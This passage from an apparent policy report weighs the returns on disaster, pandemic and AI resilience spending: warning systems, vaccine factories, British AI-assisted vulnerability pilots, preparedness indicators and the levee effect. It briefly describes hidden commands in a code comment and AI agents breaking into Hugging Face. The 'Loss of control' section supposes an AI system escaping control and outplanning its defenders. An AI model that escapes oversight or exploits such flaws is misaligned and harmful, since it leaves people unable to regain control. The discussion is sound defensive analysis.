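| Fewer deaths | 0.7 to 3.5 | 0.7 to 3.5 |
| Better forecasts in ordinary weather | 3 to 30 | 3 to 30 |
| Total | 4 to 35.5 | 4 to 35.5 |

Most of the total comes from farmers, power companies and others who use forecasts on ordinary days. If only disasters count, the return is between 1 and 5.5, which is no better than the American figures for protection. Tests of AI models might have everyday uses too, such as helping customers choose a reliable model, but a funder shouldn't assume that these uses are worth as much as those of weather forecasts.

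The comparison also understates the value of early warning, because Hallegatte valued each life saved at only $30,000 to $150,000, while American agencies use values in the millions. At $1 million each, the 23,000 lives he expected warnings to save every year would be worth 23 times the cost of the whole programme. His estimate therefore depends more on the value he assigned to a life than on almost any of his assumptions about the weather.

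Hallegatte calls his results orders of magnitude, and his inputs don't support anything more precise. He assumed that better warnings would roughly halve deaths from weather disasters, and that each country's system would cost about $50 million over five years. In estimating property savings, he assumed that false alarms cost nothing. The studies he cites also give different figures for how much damage warnings prevent. One found that 48 hours' notice of a flood can reduce damage by more than half, while another put the actual reduction at 6 per cent. Poor delivery may explain some of the difference. The authorities in Saxony issued a warning 20 hours before a flood in 2002, but 45 per cent of businesses didn't receive it directly from them.

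### What the next pound buys

A World Bank study of Tunis allows a fairer comparison because it assessed both kinds of spending in the same city. According to Hallegatte, a warning system there would return more than five times its cost, while hard protection and building retrofits would return between one and two times theirs. A government with neither should start with the warning system. Once it has one, that ratio is little help in deciding whether to spend more on it.

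The average return on resilience spending can be much higher than the return on the next dollar, as it is for hurricane protection in the United States. Building stronger homes along the Gulf and Atlantic coasts would cost $720 million for each year of construction and save $3.8 billion, a ratio of about 5. But the National Institute of Building Sciences chose the level of strength in each state by adding protection until a further step would cost more than it saved. The last step may have returned barely a dollar for each dollar spent, and strengthening the homes further would lose money despite the high average.

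Funders also need to know how much money a measure can absorb. The Global Commission on Adaptation's illustrative estimates to 2030 put net benefits at about $0.1 trillion for early warning and $4 trillion for more resilient infrastructure. At benefit-cost ratios of 10 and 4, those benefits would require roughly $11 billion of spending on warning and $1.3 trillion on infrastructure. Warning has the higher ratio but would account for less than 1 per cent of the combined spending. The commission cautions that its figures for different areas aren't fully comparable.

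Warning is especially cheap for a country if someone else has already paid for the expensive part. Hallegatte left out the cost of the satellites and global forecasts that richer countries provide. Similarly, a small country might get an excellent return from an office that passed the results of British tests of AI models to its hospitals, but Britain couldn't use that return to decide whether to pay for more tests.

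The best choice also depends on how often the danger occurs. Parts of Mumbai flood almost every year. Hallegatte points out that better drains could prevent these floods, whereas nobody can evacuate whole districts several times a year. But drains could hardly have carried away the exceptional rain of July 2005, when a warning and an evacuation would have been more useful. For AI, this suggests using standing protection against routine fraud and ransomware, and relying more on warnings and emergency plans for rare attacks that would overwhelm that protection.

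### Vaccine factories, masks and clean air

The best-known estimate of the value of pandemic preparation comes from *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2022), by the economists Rachel Glennerster, Christopher Snyder and Brandon Tan. They considered spending $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards on vaccine factories and supplies, which would give the world the capacity to vaccinate 70 per cent of its population against a new virus within six months. They estimated the frequency and severity of future pandemics from past epidemics, and counted deaths, lost output and lost education. The expected benefits exceeded the costs by more than $400 billion.

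At a 4 per cent discount rate, the programme's costs would total about $185 billion, so the benefits would be roughly three times as large. That ratio is lower than for building codes, but the net gain is equivalent to about $16 billion a year. A funder who ranked projects only by ratio might overlook the size of that gain.

The vaccine factories are response capacity, because they can't slow an outbreak until scientists have identified the virus and designed a vaccine. Scientists did this very quickly for Covid-19, but they still had no HIV vaccine four decades after discovering the virus. The estimate therefore supports pairing warning with a prepared response at least as much as it supports funding resilience first.

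Protective equipment is much cheaper. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a government buys reusable respirators for 10 million essential workers at £30 each and they last ten years, which works out at £30 million a year. If a severe pandemic has a 2 per cent chance of starting each year, the respirators are worth buying if they would prevent at least £1.5 billion of losses in that pandemic. Covid-19 cost Britain hundreds of billions of pounds, so the respirators would need to prevent only a small part of a similar loss. They would have to be in workplaces before the warning came, because distributing them from a warehouse could take too long.

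Cleaner indoor air has benefits even if no pandemic comes. William Fisk estimated in *Health and Productivity Gains from Better Indoor Environments* (2000) that healthier American buildings could save $6 billion to $14 billion a year by reducing respiratory disease. Fisk did not measure these savings directly, but his estimate didn't depend on a pandemic forecast.

### The British vulnerability pilots

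One of the few AI resilience programmes with published costs and results is British. The Cabinet Office reported in October 2026 that two pilots had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes one of the pilots, in which teams from nine government organisations used AI models to search published government code. They made 407 findings in a month, and using the models cost £13,000.

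One flaw was in code that supported an important digital service. An outsider could hide commands in a comment on a proposed change to the code, and the system would run them. An attacker might then have stolen passwords or altered the code. The centre says that departments have fixed all the critical weaknesses, and that it found no evidence of anyone exploiting any of the 407.

The models cost about £32 per finding, but that excludes staff time, and other safeguards already covered some of the weaknesses. Nobody has estimated how much harm the repairs prevented, so the pilot has no benefit-cost ratio. If each organisation used three specialists for the month at £8,000 each, the total cost would have been about £230,000. The work would then have paid for itself if it reduced the chance of a £23 million breach by one percentage point. That seems plausible for a critical public service, though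 it is only a guess.

The pilot combined warning and protection, because specialists found flaws and departments then repaired them. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre stresses that "finding isn't the same as fixing" and that AI produces possible flaws much faster than people can check them. It also found that the design of the search mattered more than the choice of model. A government that wants more of these results may therefore do better to pay for specialists than for the newest model. Like the businesses in Project Glasswing, the departments were repairing their own code. The next phase will include code that the government doesn't publish.

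### Measuring preparedness

If nobody can measure the harm that resilience prevents, a government could at least measure how prepared it is. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose indicators of three things:

- **Vulnerability** means the background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
- **Coping capacity** means what a society can use immediately after a shock, such as security specialists and medical stockpiles.
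- **Adaptive capacity** means longer-term measures, such as security standards and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

Coping capacity is similar to response capacity, and adaptive capacity includes much of what counts as standing protection. The framework could help a funder see which of the two a country lacks.

Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological threats. They found some gaps worth knowing about, including in stockpiles for health emergencies and in the government's computer security. But they didn't attempt an overall score, because they had no standard for how prepared a country ought to be. Much of the data was out of date, and nobody knows how much weight each indicator deserves. They present the framework as a preliminary aid to planning.

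*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents and applied it to Microsoft's public documents. A review like this could show whether a company offers customers monitoring tools or help after an incident, but public documents are weaker evidence of whether the tools work.

Experience with pandemics is a reason for caution about any such score. Archer and colleagues cite a study of countries' scores in official evaluations of their readiness for health emergencies. Countries with higher scores had fewer deaths from communicable diseases overall, but not fewer from Covid-19. The evaluations measured what countries had in place but couldn't measure how well leaders would use it. A funder may learn more from an exercise in which a hospital runs without its computers for a day than from a list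 of the hospital's plans.

For AI as a whole, Bengio and colleagues judge that current resilience efforts are "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to computer intrusions are relatively mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is at an early stage. Untested measures may still work; offline backups, for example, should help against an AI-enabled ransomware attack for the same reasons they help against any other. The uncertainty is greatest for measures without a long record outside AI.

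### Unfamiliar threats

Protection can fail because it was designed for a different danger. Britain entered 2020 with a stockpile of protective equipment intended for an influenza pandemic. It contained no gowns, which hospitals soon needed for Covid-19, although an advisory group had recommended buying them in 2019. The stockpile was still useful, but much less so than its size suggested.

Weakness in a system nobody thought to protect can also undo resilience in another. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because damaged roads and railways kept staff from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital could have perfect backups and still be unable to open them if its staff logged in through a cloud company that was offline.

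### Attackers who adapt

The benefit-cost ratios for natural disasters probably overstate what partial protection can do against a determined attacker, who can search for the weaknesses that remain. Suppose a hospital has ten equally serious flaws and repairs eight. If accidents triggered the flaws at random, the repairs would reduce the risk by 80 per cent. An attacker patient enough to try all ten would still get in, though the repairs would deter people with less time or skill.

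Attackers may also change their methods. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), by Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, found that after airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. A study that counted only hijackings would have overstated the detectors' benefit.

AI tools that find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. According to AISI, the best open-weight models are now 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months in its earlier measurement. A government that searches its code with the newest closed model may have about half a year to finish repairs before anyone can download a model of similar ability. In biology, Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

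### The levee effect

Protection can lead people to take more risk. Researchers call this the levee effect, because people build more houses behind a levee once the area seems safe. Suppose an area has £100 million of property, all of which a flood would destroy, and a levee reduces the yearly chance of a flood from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The average loss falls from £10 million a year to £1 million. If new building behind the levee then raises the value of property to £500 million, the average loss rises to £5 million a year and a single flood does five times as much damage. The new buildings are valuable, but a study that ignored them would overstate how much the levee reduced losses.

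There is some evidence that the effect can increase deaths. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ruknul Ferdous and colleagues, 2020) compares areas along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. Areas with stronger flood protection had become more densely populated, and they had higher death rates in the 2017 floods than less protected areas. The 2017 floods alone can't establish how common this is. Hallegatte thinks dikes are useful only alongside limits on building in risky areas, and that without those limits they can do serious harm. He thinks stronger school buildings don't have this problem.

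The AI equivalent of building behind the levee is giving AI systems more to do. A power company that trusts its defences might let AI agents run more of the grid and stop training staff to run it by hand. Simons and colleagues note that society becomes more vulnerable to a technology's failures as critical services come to depend on it. Funders could reduce the levee effect by paying for protection only if the company also keeps a manual alternative and practises using it.

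### Budgets in quiet years

Protection works only as long as someone maintains it. When Cyclone Sidr struck Bangladesh in 2007, good forecasts and an evacuation of 3.2 million people kept deaths to about 3,400, compared with more than 140,000 in a similar storm in 1991. But poor maintenance had left only about 60 per cent of the cyclone shelters usable. In 2006 California spent more than $200 million on mobile hospitals, ventilators and masks for a pandemic, but in 2011 it stopped paying for their upkeep to save $5.8 million a year. The *Los Angeles Times* reported the cut in 2020, when the state needed the equipment.

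Success makes cuts to preparedness funding more likely. Archer and colleagues describe a paradox in which good preparation makes an epidemic seem less dangerous, so the savings are hard to demonstrate. They cite an estimate that the world needs about $30 billion a year for health emergency preparedness and is $10 billion short. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

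A benefit-cost ratio usually assumes that the protection will still be in place when disaster strikes. If a response team has a 10 per cent chance of losing its funding each year, it has about a one in three chance of surviving a decade. Funders could pay for several years of upkeep at the start, or choose measures that need less of it. Thick walls need little upkeep, but computer security needs constant work because new flaws keep appearing. Developers have weak incentives to pay for that work because, as Bengio and colleagues note, they bear only part of the cost of the risks they create.

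Warning systems face the same budget pressure. However, in a quiet year, an evaluation institute that publishes monthly results can show voters its work more easily than a hospital with an unused backup can.

### Loss of control

The return is hardest to estimate for protection against an AI system that escapes human control. There is no historical record from which to calculate a ratio, and the Australian trial didn't cover this risk. The Cabinet Office has said the British government will explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from such a system, but officials haven't worked out the details yet.

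Ordinary security should help against agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, because such agents, like human hackers, need weaknesses to exploit. Separate networks and limited permissions could reduce the damage an agent does before someone stops it. But a system that could plan better than its defenders might find the few weaknesses they had missed. Resilience spending could then give people more time, though it would avert a catastrophe only if they had a way to use that time to regain control.

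### General and threat-specific protection

Simons and colleagues write that resilience is always resilience to something, but also that people can build it without listing every possible failure. Both can be true because some measures protect against many threats and others against only one.

| Measure | What it protects against | What a funder needs to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Offline backups | Ransomware, fires, faulty AI agents | Which records matter most |
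| Clean indoor air | Most airborne diseases | Where people gather |
| Vaccine factories | Many viruses, once a vaccine exists | How to make the vaccine, before production starts |
| Stockpile of one vaccine | One disease, or a few related ones | Which disease is coming |
| Software patch | One flaw | Where the flaw is |

General protection is attractive when nobody knows which threat will come. Suppose there are ten threats, each with an expected loss of £10 million a year. For the same price, a government can buy a general measure that cuts every loss by 20 per cent or a specific one that cuts a single loss by 80 per cent. The general measure saves £20 million a year and the specific one only £8 million.

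If a warning shows that one threat accounts for £60 million of the £100 million, the general measure still saves £20 million, but the specific measure against that threat saves £48 million. In this example, specific protection is the better buy whenever one threat makes up more than a quarter of the expected loss.

Bengio and colleagues observe that targeted measures are hard to design without knowing which AI risks are most likely or most serious. A funder with little information therefore has good reason to start with backups and clean air, and to wait for better evidence before buying a large stockpile against one disease. The exception is a stockpile that would take longer to build than a warning is likely to allow.
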